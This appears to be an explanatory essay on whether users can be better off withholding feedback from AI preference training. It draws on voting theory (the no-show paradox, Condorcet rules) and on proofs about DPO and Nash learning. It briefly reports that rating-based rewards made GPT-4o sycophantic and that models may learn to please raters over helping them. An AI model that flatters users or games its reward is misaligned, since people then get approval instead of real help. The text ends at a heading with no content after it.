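# Whether users can be better off withholding feedback from AI preference training

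## Feedback, preference training and what withholding would change

Preference training is the stage of building an AI model in which the developer adjusts it to produce answers that people rate or rank more highly. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of documents, and usually fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The ratings and rankings come from paid raters, who compare answers, and from users of products such as ChatGPT, who click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply.

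People who give feedback disagree, and the developer has one model to train for all of them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that preference training therefore contains an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one outcome, and that developers should borrow from social choice theory, which studies such procedures. An old finding in that field, the no-show paradox, is that under some voting rules a voter can get a better result by not voting. The parallel question for AI is whether a user who gives honest feedback can end up with a model they like less than the one they would have got by giving none. Most users already rarely rate anything, and their silence may distort what models learn.

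Here, a user withholds feedback when they could give an honest rating or comparison but give none. The term does not cover giving a false one.

### From a judgement to a changed model

Suppose a user sees two answers to a question and picks one. The resulting record has three parts: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe what usually happens next, a sequence that researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fits a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to score answers. Behind it stands a statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer x to a prompt a positive strength u(x) and sets the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers x to another answer y at

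P(x beats y) = u(x) / (u(x) + u(y)).

An answer of strength 3 beats an answer of strength 1 three times out of four. The reward model's score r(x) is the logarithm of the strength u(x), so u(x) = e^(r(x)). Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make people's judgements as probable as possible under the formula.

Then comes the policy update. A policy is the model seen as a set of probabilities: π(x) is the chance that it gives answer x. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the high scorers, with a penalty for moving too far. The quantity to maximise is

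(average of r(x) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ ρ).

Here ρ is the reference distribution, the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from ρ, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

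π(x) = ρ(x) × u(x)^(1/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's new chance is its old chance times a power of its strength.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They rearranged the last formula so that the policy itself expresses the score, and trained the policy straight on the comparisons. For one comparison in which a person preferred x to y, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

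−log σ( β log(π(x)/ρ(x)) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) ).

The symbols π, ρ and β mean what they meant above, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The total loss is the average over all comparisons. Each log ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability from its starting point, so the loss falls when the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. Each comparison's effect on the model is proportional to the probability that the partly trained model implies for the opposite judgement. A judgement the model already predicts at 95 per cent gets a weight of 0.05, and one it predicts at 5 per cent gets 0.95, so a user who disagrees with the existing data has more influence per comparison than one who agrees with it.

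*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different target, known as NLHF. The method first learns how likely people are to prefer one answer to another for every pair, without assuming that each answer has a single strength. It then seeks a policy whose answers no rival policy's answers would beat on average. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, such a policy can spread its probability over several answers.

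A small example shows how much one judgement can matter under the Bradley–Terry formulas. Suppose a model starts out giving two answers to a prompt, A and B, equally often. Ten users compare them, and six prefer A while four prefer B, so the fitted strengths are 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power and the model gives A 98 per cent of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that a small gap between scores shifts a lot of probability in this way when the pull towards the reference distribution is weak. If an eleventh user then reports preferring B, B's chance at β = 0.1 rises from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent.

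The result also depends on the model's starting point. If the model had begun by giving A only 20 per cent of the time, the first ten judgements with β = 1 would have raised A to just 27 per cent, even though most of the users preferred it.

### Who gives feedback, and in what form

Preference data has traditionally come from paid comparisons. Researchers have recruited raters through Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and similar services, as Conitzer and colleagues record, and have asked them to judge by set criteria such as "helpful" or "unbiased". A paid rater can therefore answer honestly without reporting what they would like for themselves. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers also keep only the majority's verdict on each pair. One rater's judgement then changes the data only if it tips the majority.

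Some products also show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its tool for people who build with its models, covers this "preference voting" alongside thumbs ratings and written comments. Each choice gives a winner and a loser for one prompt, which is the form of data the Bradley–Terry and DPO formulas need. Unlike paid raters, users can ignore the question.

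A volunteered rating is a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or reaction that a user chooses to give. It concerns a single answer, so the developer needs a training method that doesn't rely on comparing a preferred answer with a rejected one. Conitzer and colleagues mention one candidate, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a loss function for unpaired judgements. Another is a classifier that predicts the rating. The clearest public account of this second method comes from Meta, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They assembled a million examples and labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so they oversampled replies with hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. They then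 trained a language model of 8 billion parameters on these labels to estimate the chance that a reply would receive a heart.

That estimate became one of three rewards for training a larger, 70-billion-parameter model. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from paid annotators' comparisons. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. The model wrote four answers at a time, the update used the best one, and a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

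In this design, a user who liked a reply but did not react produced a 0, the same label as a user who hated it. The effect of withholding feedback on a model therefore depends on how the developer treats missing clicks.

### What companies disclose

Companies have disclosed only part of how they use feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) says that the company uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach its models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, which the company soon withdrew, introduced an extra reward signal based on those ratings. According to the same post, OpenAI used side-by-side comparisons, together with thumbs and usage patterns, in small trials of a finished candidate before deciding whether to release it. A user's choice between two answers can therefore affect which model the public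 gets, even if no model has trained on that choice.

More documents have since appeared because a European rule requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among its material for reinforcement learning, and states that the company may train on chats and coding sessions when a user has sent feedback through the thumbs buttons or has otherwise agreed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is vaguer. It covers interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals, but has no separate entry for ratings. Google's privacy notice for its Gemini apps (2026) includes improving its generative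 models among the company's uses of people's data.

Neither the Anthropic summary nor the OpenAI one gives the number of ratings, their weight relative to other rewards or the method of preference training, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether a thumbs-down today affects training through a reward model, a loss like DPO's or a filter on the data.

Rating a reply can also let a company use the conversation itself, separately from using the rating as a label. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out of training can still rate a reply, and the company may then train on the entire conversation around it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers consumer users, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a thumbs click and may train on the feedback. For someone who has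 otherwise opted out, withholding a rating also withholds the conversation's text, which can shape a model whether the rating is positive or negative.

### Where the comparison with voting breaks down

Much of the theory on whether people can benefit from withholding their preferences comes from the study of elections, and its results do not automatically apply to preference training. In the textbook election, there are a few fixed candidates, each voter can rank all of them, and the rule picks a winner. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe how preference training differs. Each rater sees a small sample of answers, often two at a time, with no guarantee about who compares what. The raters may not resemble the population. The possible answers are unlimited, so the developer needs scores for answers that nobody has judged. Halpern and colleagues point out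 that the learned scores must generalize from judged answers to new ones, from the training prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to the wider public.

Abstaining from preference training differs from abstaining in an election, where a voter who stays at home withdraws a whole ballot. A chatbot user can rate one reply and skip the next fifty, and that one rating may change how the model responds to prompts the user never thought about.

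The outcome is also a set of probabilities, and it depends on where the model started. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) accounts for this by treating a training method as a voting rule that takes in people's comparisons and the reference distribution and returns a new distribution. The paper leaves out generalisation to other answers so that any odd behaviour must come from the aggregation itself. This keeps the proofs clean, but they don't cover what a comparison does to answers outside the pair.

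### What it means to be better off

Let D be everyone else's feedback and d be one user's honest feedback. Suppose two models are trained with the same method from the same starting point, the first on D and the second on D plus d. The user is better off withholding d if the first model is better by their own preferences, rather than by the developer's benchmarks or the average user's opinion. If the developer records a lack of feedback as a 0, as Meta did, the first model's training data must include that 0.

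A user's ranking of answers does not always determine which of two models is better by their own preferences. If someone ranks A above B above C, one model might always give B while another gives A half the time and C the other half. Choosing between these models requires some measure of how much better A is than B. A narrower test that avoids this problem is whether honest feedback lowered the chance of the user's favourite answer or raised the chance of their least favourite.

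One person's stake can also be very different from a group's. If the earlier example has 10,000 users, 6,000 for A and 4,000 for B, with β = 0.1 and an even start, the trained model gives B about 1.7 per cent of the time. One more supporter of B would raise that by roughly four thousandths of a percentage point, so it hardly matters to that person whether they click. If 1,000 of the 4,000 stay silent, B drops to 0.1 per cent. If all 4,000 do, every comparison favours A, the Bradley–Terry fit has no finite solution, and the DPO loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero. Holliday and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis of DPO by requiring that chains of preferences link the answers in both directions. In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of judgements meet this condition.

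When there are only two answers, each with a freely adjustable score, supporters of B cannot benefit from withholding feedback, either individually or as a group. Their silence helps supporters of A and hurts anyone who would have liked B but had no chance to rate. The effect on one of these parties is weak evidence of the effect on the others. A group can lose heavily when many members abstain, even if each member's own abstention does that member almost no harm, and a user might gain from withholding feedback while leaving other people with a worse model.

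Users could be better off withholding feedback for several reasons. The rule that aggregates ratings may give a user a worse result because they took part, as voting rules can in the no-show paradox. The model may generalise badly, so that a sound judgement about one answer makes its behaviour worse elsewhere. Other people may know more than the user, whose rating then only dilutes theirs. Rating takes effort and sometimes means giving up privacy, so withholding can be the better choice even when the model would turn out the same either way. Training on ratings may also teach the model to give answers that raters approve of more but that help them less.

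## Voting theory: when abstaining gives a voter a better result

A voting rule satisfies participation if no voter ever gets a worse result by casting an honest ballot than by abstaining. Instant-runoff voting, which San Francisco and Minneapolis use for city elections, fails this test. Each voter ranks the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate on it, and the count is repeated. Social choice theorists also call this rule single transferable vote, a name that includes the version for electing several winners.

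Suppose 25 voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 10 | C | B | A |

A has 8 first choices, B has 7 and C has 10, so B is eliminated. Four of B's ballots pass to C and three to A, and C beats A by 14 to 11. Suppose two of the eight voters who rank A first abstain. A then has only 6 first choices and is eliminated instead of B. All six of A's ballots pass to B, who beats C by 13 to 10. The two abstainers prefer B to C, so they get a better result by not voting.

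Their ballots hurt them by keeping A in the race long enough to eliminate B, the only candidate who could beat C. Their abstention also helps most of the other voters, since 15 of the 25 prefer B to C, and hurts only C's ten supporters. In the earlier case of two answers, B's supporters could only hurt themselves by staying silent, but with a third option, abstaining can help the voters who do it.

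A single abstention would not have decided the outcome here, because A and B would then tie for last place. But whenever a group of like-minded voters can gain by leaving, there is also an electorate in which one of them can gain alone. If the group leaves one at a time and the result is better for them at the end than at the start, at least one departure must have improved it.

Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams named the no-show paradox in 1983. Their example, reproduced in Hofbauer's (2019) thesis *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, has 1,610 voters. One candidate wins the final round by 966 votes to 644. If two supporters of the runner-up had stayed at home, the third candidate would have won by 917 to 691. The paradox can therefore occur even when the final round is lopsided, as long as the race to avoid elimination is close.

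### Why adding up scores avoids the problem

Under a scoring rule, each ballot gives a fixed number of points to each place in the ranking, and the candidate with the most points wins. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, lists the common versions. Plurality gives one point to the first choice and none to the rest. With m candidates, Borda's rule gives m − 1 points to the first choice, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero for the last.

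A scoring rule cannot produce the no-show paradox if a higher place never earns fewer points than a lower one and the rule breaks ties in a fixed order. Suppose Y wins when a certain voter abstains, and that voter prefers Y to X. Without the voter's ballot, Y has at least as many points as X. The ballot gives Y at least as many points as it gives X, so X cannot overtake Y. If the two are tied with the ballot, they were also tied without it, and the tie-break that favoured Y still does. Voting therefore cannot make X win. In the 25-voter election, Borda's rule gives B 32 points, C 24 and A 19, and B wins whether or not the two voters vote.

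A similar proof covers rules that work with amounts of welfare instead of places in a ranking. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, showed that a rule satisfies participation if it always picks an outcome with the largest total welfare. Let W(x) be the total welfare that everyone else gets from outcome x, and let v(x) be one voter's own. The rule picks p if the voter takes part and q if not. Then

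W(p) + v(p) ≥ W(q) + v(q), and W(q) ≥ W(p).

The first inequality holds because p is the best outcome when the voter is included, and the second because q is the best outcome when the voter is left out. Adding them gives v(p) ≥ v(q). The proof also works if v is the combined welfare of a group, so a group's total welfare cannot fall when the group takes part, although some of its members may be worse off.

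A rule that maximises the welfare of the worst-off participant also passes, again with a fixed order for breaking ties. Let m(x) be the lowest welfare among the others under outcome x. Since q wins without the voter, m(q) ≥ m(p). Suppose the voter prefers q, so that v(q) > v(p). Once the voter counts, the lowest welfare under q is the smaller of m(q) and v(q), which is at least the smaller of m(p) and v(p), so p can win only through a tie. A tie requires m(p) = m(q), which means the two outcomes also tied without the voter, and the fixed order that chose q then must choose it again.

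Both proofs assume that people report their welfare honestly and on a common scale, and neither rules out that someone could gain by exaggerating. Small changes to the rule can also make their conclusions fail. One example is a rule that picks the answer with the highest median grade. Three people grade two answers. Two of them call A fair and B poor, and the third calls A poor and B good. The median grade is fair for A and poor for B, so A wins. Two more people then call A excellent and B good. A's median is still fair, but B's rises to good, so their votes make B win even though they both preferred A.

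Preference training introduces another such change because its usual objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty. The proof would still hold for total reward minus a fixed penalty, because the penalty could be counted as part of W. With an average, each new user shrinks everyone else's share while the penalty stays the same size. Suppose a model starts out giving A and B equally often, β = 1, and the reward is the welfare users report. If one user values A 1 unit more than B, the trained model gives A 73 per cent of the time. If a second user also prefers A, but only by 0.1, the average advantage of A drops to 0.55 and the model gives A only 63 per cent of the time. The second user would have got a better result by abstaining. Plain comparisons between two answers avoid this problem because they don't record how strongly anyone feels.

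### Electing the candidate whom majorities prefer

In the 25-voter election, B beats A head to head by 17 to 8 and C by 15 to 10. A candidate who beats every other head to head is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such a candidate should always be elected. Under a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, B would have won here, and the two voters would have gained nothing by abstaining.

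A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. In *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox* (1988), Hervé Moulin proved that, with at least four candidates and enough voters, any rule that picks a single winner and always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one must violate participation. This means that in some elections a voter gets a better result by abstaining. The theorem holds however the rule chooses when majority preferences form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. Moulin's proof needed 25 voters, and a later one needed 21. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) reduced the number to 12 and showed that it can go no lower with four candidates.

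Their proof is short enough to follow by hand. It starts with ten voters: two rank the candidates ABDC, three BDCA, three CABD and two DCAB. Swapping A with D and B with C produces the same list of ballots, so showing that neither A nor B can win is enough, because the same steps with the names swapped rule out D and C.

Suppose A or B wins, and then two voters who rank the candidates ABCD join. Under the participation criterion, joining can't give them a worse result, so the winner is still A or B.

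- If it is A, remove two of the BDCA voters. They rank A last, and participation forbids that they gain by leaving, so A still wins. Add one voter who ranks ACDB, and A must win again. But C now beats each of the other three by 6 to 5.
- If it is B, remove one DCAB voter, who ranks B last, and B still wins. Then remove two CABD voters. They cannot gain by leaving, so the winner is B or D.
  - If it is B, add two voters who rank BADC. B must still win, but A is now the Condorcet winner.
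  - If it is D, remove one ABCD voter and add three who rank DCBA. D must still win, but B is now the Condorcet winner.

Every case leads to a contradiction, and none involves an electorate of more than 12 voters. Adding candidates at the bottom of every ballot makes no difference.

Brandt, Geist and Peters found this argument with a SAT solver, a program that takes a list of true-or-false conditions and either finds a way to satisfy them all or proves that there is none. They wanted to give the solver four variables for each possible set of ballots, one for each candidate who might win. The conditions would require a voting rule to choose exactly one winner, to choose the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, and never to give voters a worse result for joining. But four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, so each additional voter multiplies the number of cases by 24. The team therefore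 began with rules that depend only on the majority margins between pairs of candidates. Even then, the problem for 15 voters had 50 million variables and 2 billion conditions, and the solver took 50 minutes.

When the solver reported that no rule could meet the conditions, other software searched for a small subset of them that already conflicted, so that a person could read the reason. The first proof for 12 voters applied only to rules based on margins, but it used just 10 of the 24 rankings. The team then searched full sets of ballots made up of those ten rankings, without the restriction to margins, and again found a contradiction. For 11 voters, the solver found a rule that meets the conditions. It is a look-up table with 1,204,215 entries, and no shorter description was known. It almost always agrees with maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad.

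Maximin is also the exception that Moulin found for three candidates. With a fixed order for breaking ties, it elects every Condorcet winner and satisfies participation for any number of voters. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) proved that among Condorcet rules whose result stays the same when every ballot is doubled, only maximin and rules that choose from among its winners avoid the paradox. Several well-known rules, such as Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs, give the same result as maximin when there are three candidates. Brandt, Geist and Peters showed that with four candidates, every version of maximin fails participation with as few as seven voters, and every version of Kemeny's rule with as few as four.

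The exception for three or fewer options gives little reassurance about preference training, because a chatbot can answer most prompts in far more than three ways. The theorem applies only to procedures that return one definite result and always choose the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, when there is one. It doesn't apply to Borda's rule, which sometimes passes over the Condorcet winner.

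### When a ballot hurts its own first choice

In the 25-voter election, two people helped their last choice win by voting. This is worse than an ordinary no-show paradox, in which voting might get someone their third choice instead of their second. In 2001 Joaquín Pérez identified two such extreme cases, which Hofbauer describes in a survey of the field. In the positive strong paradox, a voter's favourite wins if the voter abstains and loses if the voter votes. In the negative strong paradox, the voter's least favourite wins only if the voter votes.

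A rule satisfies positive involvement if it never produces the positive strong paradox, and negative involvement if it never produces the negative strong paradox. Each criterion is weaker than participation, so failing either is a more basic defect than failing participation alone. Both match the earlier, narrower test of whether a user is better off, since they depend only on which option a person likes best or least.

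Instant-runoff voting satisfies positive involvement. A ballot that ranks X first counts for X in every round until X is eliminated, so adding such ballots raises X's count in those rounds without changing any other candidate's. If X would have won without them, X still wins. The rule fails negative involvement, as the example of the 25 voters shows.

Most of the familiar Condorcet rules fail both tests. Pérez found that maximin passes both and that Young's rule, which elects the candidate who could become a Condorcet winner after the fewest voters leave, passes the negative one. These exceptions depend on every voter ranking the candidates without ties. Duddy proved in *Condorcet's Principle and the Strong No-Show Paradoxes* (2014) that when there are at least four candidates and voters may rank some of them equal, every rule that elects Condorcet winners produces both paradoxes. Ties are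 common in feedback on AI answers, since two replies to a simple question are often equally good.

### How often it happens

An impossibility theorem requires only one case in which a voter gets a better result by abstaining, and such cases might be too rare for voters to worry about. Estimates of their frequency range from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

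McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, used ballots from 361 real elections: 304 political elections in the United States, 30 in Scotland and 27 held by the American Psychological Association. They reduced each election to its last three candidates and tested whether adding identical ballots that ranked a losing candidate last could make that candidate win. They compared the results with two mathematical models of very large electorates. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, simulated voters whose preferences follow a single dimension, such as political left to right. All the figures below are for instant-runoff voting.

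| Elections | What counts as a case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 361 real elections | Some people who ranked the winner last could have changed the winner by staying at home | 2 elections (0.6%) |
| The same 361 | Extra ballots ranking a loser last could have made that loser win | 12 elections (3.3%) |
| Model with every split of voters among the six rankings equally likely | The same, with extra ballots | 7.3% |
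| Model in which each voter picks one of the six rankings at random | The same, with extra ballots | 15.8% |
| Simulated voters on a line, nine candidates | Some group could get a winner whom all its members prefer by staying at home | Up to about 95% |

Only the first row concerns people who actually voted and would have gained by abstaining. The 3.3 per cent depends on adding hypothetical voters, sometimes very many. In a 2023 Minneapolis city council election with 7,899 voters, it would have taken at least 2,924 identical extra ballots to elect the candidate those ballots ranked last. In an Oakland school board election with 26,432 voters, 38 would have been enough. McCune and Wilson regard models like their two as upper bounds, because real voters' preferences are less evenly scattered. The risk is concentrated in elections where the instant-runoff winner did not have the most first choices.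 Of the 26 such elections, 12 were open to the paradox.

Mohsin's 95 per cent comes from two of the four methods used to generate voters, and the figures were lower for preferences with a looser one-dimensional structure. The mechanism is the same as in the 25-voter example. Suppose five candidates are ordered from left to right and the centrist wins. If some far-left voters stay at home, the far-left candidate is eliminated early and the remaining votes on that side go to the moderate left candidate, who can then outlast the centrist. An optimisation program with access to every ballot searched for a group of any size whose members would all gain, so the figure measures how often an opportunity exists, rather than how often a voter would find it.

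Mohsin also tested what a few voters with the same ranking could expect from abstaining. With five evenly spaced candidates, abstaining gave a voter whose favourite was second from the left and whose second choice was on the far left a better winner in 5.5 per cent of the simulated elections and a worse one in 0.9 per cent. For a voter whose favourite was on the far left, it gave a better winner in 2.5 per cent and a worse one in 4.9 per cent. In most elections, neither voter's absence changed anything. For some voters, abstaining can therefore be more likely to help than hurt even if they don't know how others will vote, but they would have to know where they stand relative to everyone else.

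Under the same one-dimensional preferences, Condorcet rules never produce the paradox. There is always a candidate whom no other beats head to head, and a Condorcet rule elects that candidate. If voters who prefer B to the winner abstain, the winner's lead over B grows, so B cannot win. Moulin's theorem depends on circular majorities, which cannot occur when preferences are one-dimensional.

These percentages are not estimates for AI feedback. The training methods described earlier do not eliminate answers in rounds, and nobody knows how often users' preferences over answers fall on a line. As in voting, how often withholding feedback helps a user depends heavily on the rule and on the pattern of disagreement, so a low rate under one rule is little evidence about the rate under another.

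A voting rule may be unacceptable even if it rarely rewards abstaining. Under the seat allocation rules in Germany's 2005 federal election, a party could lose a seat by winning more votes, and supporters of the Christian Democrats in one Dresden constituency could help their party by voting against it. Germans call this effect negative vote weight. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that it violated the constitution's guarantee of equal and direct suffrage, and rejected the defence that voters could hardly predict or exploit it. Hofbauer points out that checking whether abstaining would help is no harder than working out the election result, because there is only one way to abstain, whereas a voter who wants to lie has many false rankings to try.

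### When the result is a lottery

A trained model is in effect a lottery over answers. A person's ranking of answers does not always determine which of two lotteries they prefer, so the participation criterion needs a new definition for lotteries.

One way to compare lotteries is by stochastic dominance. A lottery dominates another, for a given voter, if it offers at least as high a chance of the voter's favourite, at least as high a chance of one of their top two, and so on down the ranking. For someone who ranks A above B above C, a lottery that gives A two-thirds of the time and C one-third dominates one that gives each candidate a third. Brandt, Geist and Peters point out that one lottery dominates another exactly when its expected utility (the average value of its outcomes to the voter, weighted by probability) is at least as high for every set of utilities that fits the ranking. Often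 neither lottery dominates, as in the earlier choice between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, and comparing them then requires knowing the voter's utilities as well as the ranking.

Participation has a strong and an ordinary version. Strong participation requires that the lottery a voter gets by voting always dominates the one they would get by abstaining, so voting never leaves them worse off, whatever their utilities. Ordinary participation requires only that abstaining never produces a strictly dominant lottery. When neither lottery dominates, a rule can satisfy ordinary participation even though some voters would be better off abstaining.

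Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice satisfies strong participation. When a voter joins, their favourite's chance of winning rises and every other candidate's chance shrinks in the same proportion, so the result can only improve for that voter. But this rule gives a candidate with 10 per cent of first choices a 10 per cent chance of winning, even if everyone else hates them. Brandt, Geist and Peters extended their theorem to lotteries and found the same threshold. With at least four candidates and 12 voters, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner violates strong participation.

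The Condorcet rule that comes closest uses maximal lotteries. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate gets all the probability, and if majorities go in a circle, several candidates share it. Brandl and colleagues proved that this rule satisfies ordinary participation, even for groups. They scored each voter's view of a pair of candidates as +1 or −1. Under this scoring, a voter prefers one lottery to another if a draw from the first is more likely to beat a draw from the second than to lose to it. The scoring turns a maximal lottery into a kind of welfare maximiser, so they could use the two-inequality proof given above. Conversely, they proved that any Condorcet rule that satisfies participation in this sense, and whose result doesn't change when the whole electorate is copied, must choose maximal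 lotteries.

A voter can still lose by voting, as in this example. Nine people vote, three for each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 6 to 3, and the maximal lottery gives every candidate a one-third chance. If a tenth person votes ABC, A beats B and B beats C by 7 to 3, while C beats A by only 6 to 4. In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are now 4, 4 and 2, so the lottery becomes 40 per cent A, 20 per cent B and 40 per cent C.

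The newcomer's vote has raised the chances of both their favourite and their least favourite candidate and lowered the chances of the one in between. Neither lottery dominates the other. If A is worth 1 to the newcomer and C is worth 0, voting helps them when B is worth less than 0.5 and hurts them when B is worth more. If B is worth 0.9, voting lowers their expected utility from 0.63 to 0.58. The newcomer ranked C last and made C more likely, so the example also violates the lottery version of negative involvement. The target policy in NLHF is a maximal lottery over answers, and Holliday and colleagues have proved involvement failures for both NLHF and DPO.

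## Proofs about DPO and Nash learning on a fixed set of answers

Holliday and colleagues proved that DPO and NLHF can both make an answer less likely because one more person ranked it first. Their proofs concern a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. Each person compares some or all of the answers and may call two equal. The proofs assume that training reaches the exact optimum of its objective and that each answer's probability can move freely. All the proofs have passed a computer check in the proof language Lean.

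For DPO, the optimum is the formula given earlier for RLHF,

π(x) = ρ(x) × u(x)^(1/β) / Z,

so the failures described below also affect RLHF with a separate reward model if every answer's score can move freely.

### Why DPO looked safe

The Bradley–Terry model is closely related to Borda's rule, which cannot produce the no-show paradox. Suppose n people each rank every answer. Each pair of answers then has n comparisons, and an answer's Borda score B(x) is the number of comparisons it wins. At the best-fitting strengths, the number of wins the model expects for each answer equals the number it actually has:

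B(x) = n × (sum, over every other answer y, of u(x)/(u(x) + u(y))).

Adding n/2 to both sides counts x's comparison with itself as half a win for each person, so the sum now runs over the whole list. The right-hand side is now the same function for every answer, and it increases with u(x). An answer with more Borda points must therefore have a higher strength. Because of this result, many researchers now associate DPO with Borda voting. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

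The result covers only the order of the strengths. DPO's probabilities also depend on the ratios between them, and the ratio between two answers' strengths can fall while the gap between their Borda points grows.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that even the order of the fitted strengths can change if people skip some comparisons. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. If everyone compares every pair, each answer wins equally often, so the strengths are equal. If nobody compares A with C, the data contain only the two-to-one majorities for A over B and for B over C, and the fitted strengths are 4, 2 and 1. If the model starts with equal probabilities and β = 1, it then gives A 57 per cent of the time instead of 33, although two-thirds of these people prefer C to A.

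### A vote that hurts its own first choice

Suppose ten people rank three answers. Nine rank x first, y second and z third, and one ranks z first, x second and y third. An eleventh person then ranks x first, z second and y third. The table shows each answer's wins and its fitted strength, with z's strength set to 1.

| Answer | Wins, 10 people | Wins, 11 people | Strength, 10 people | Strength, 11 people |
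|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 19 | 21 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| y | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| z | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The newcomer gives x two more wins and z one, so x's lead over z in Borda points grows from 17 to 18. But the ratio of x's strength to z's falls from 51.4 to 41.6.

The fall happens because the Bradley–Terry fit gives more weight to judgements it predicts to be less likely. With ten people, the fitted strengths imply that x beats z 98 per cent of the time and y 92 per cent of the time, while z beats y only 18 per cent of the time. A judgement's pull on the scores is proportional to the probability of the opposite judgement, so the newcomer's preference for x over z has a pull of 0.02, x over y has 0.08, and z over y has 0.82. The ballot's net upward pull is 0.10 on x's score and 0.80 on z's, so both answers gain on y, but z gains more.

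Whether this matters depends on the starting model. If the model almost never gives y, x's gain on y barely matters, and the outcome depends on x's loss to z. Suppose ρ makes x and z equally likely after training on the first ten people. The newcomer's ballot then lowers x's chance from 50 per cent to 45 per cent at β = 1, and to 11 per cent at β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper. The other nine people who rank x first also lose, and only the person who ranks z first gains.

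The newcomer has other options besides giving a full ranking or staying silent:

| What the eleventh person reports | u(x)/u(z) | Chance of x, β = 1 | Chance of x, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.4 | 50% | 50% |
| All three comparisons | 41.6 | 45% | 11% |
| Only x over y and x over z | 56.9 | 53% | 73% |
| Only z over y | 37.6 | 42% | 4% |

This person does best by withholding one comparison and giving the other two. That agrees with another theorem of Holliday and colleagues, that DPO satisfies monotonicity for every β and every ρ, so adding a comparison in favour of x never lowers x's chance. Someone who sees their favourite next to another answer can safely choose it. Honestly comparing two answers they like less can hurt them, and a product that shows users two answers at a time may show them only those two. To gain by withholding that comparison, though, the user would have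 to know that a better answer than either exists and that the model hardly ever gives y.

A group can also hurt itself by taking part. Suppose more people with the newcomer's ranking join, with β = 1 and the same starting model. When six have joined, u(x)/u(z) is 32.9. The seventh person helps x slightly by raising the ratio to exactly 33, which gives x a 39 per cent chance. But the group needs 32 members, more than three times the original ten, before x does better than if they had all stayed silent. A person can therefore gain by joining a group whose members would all be better off if none of them took part.

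### How lopsided the starting model must be

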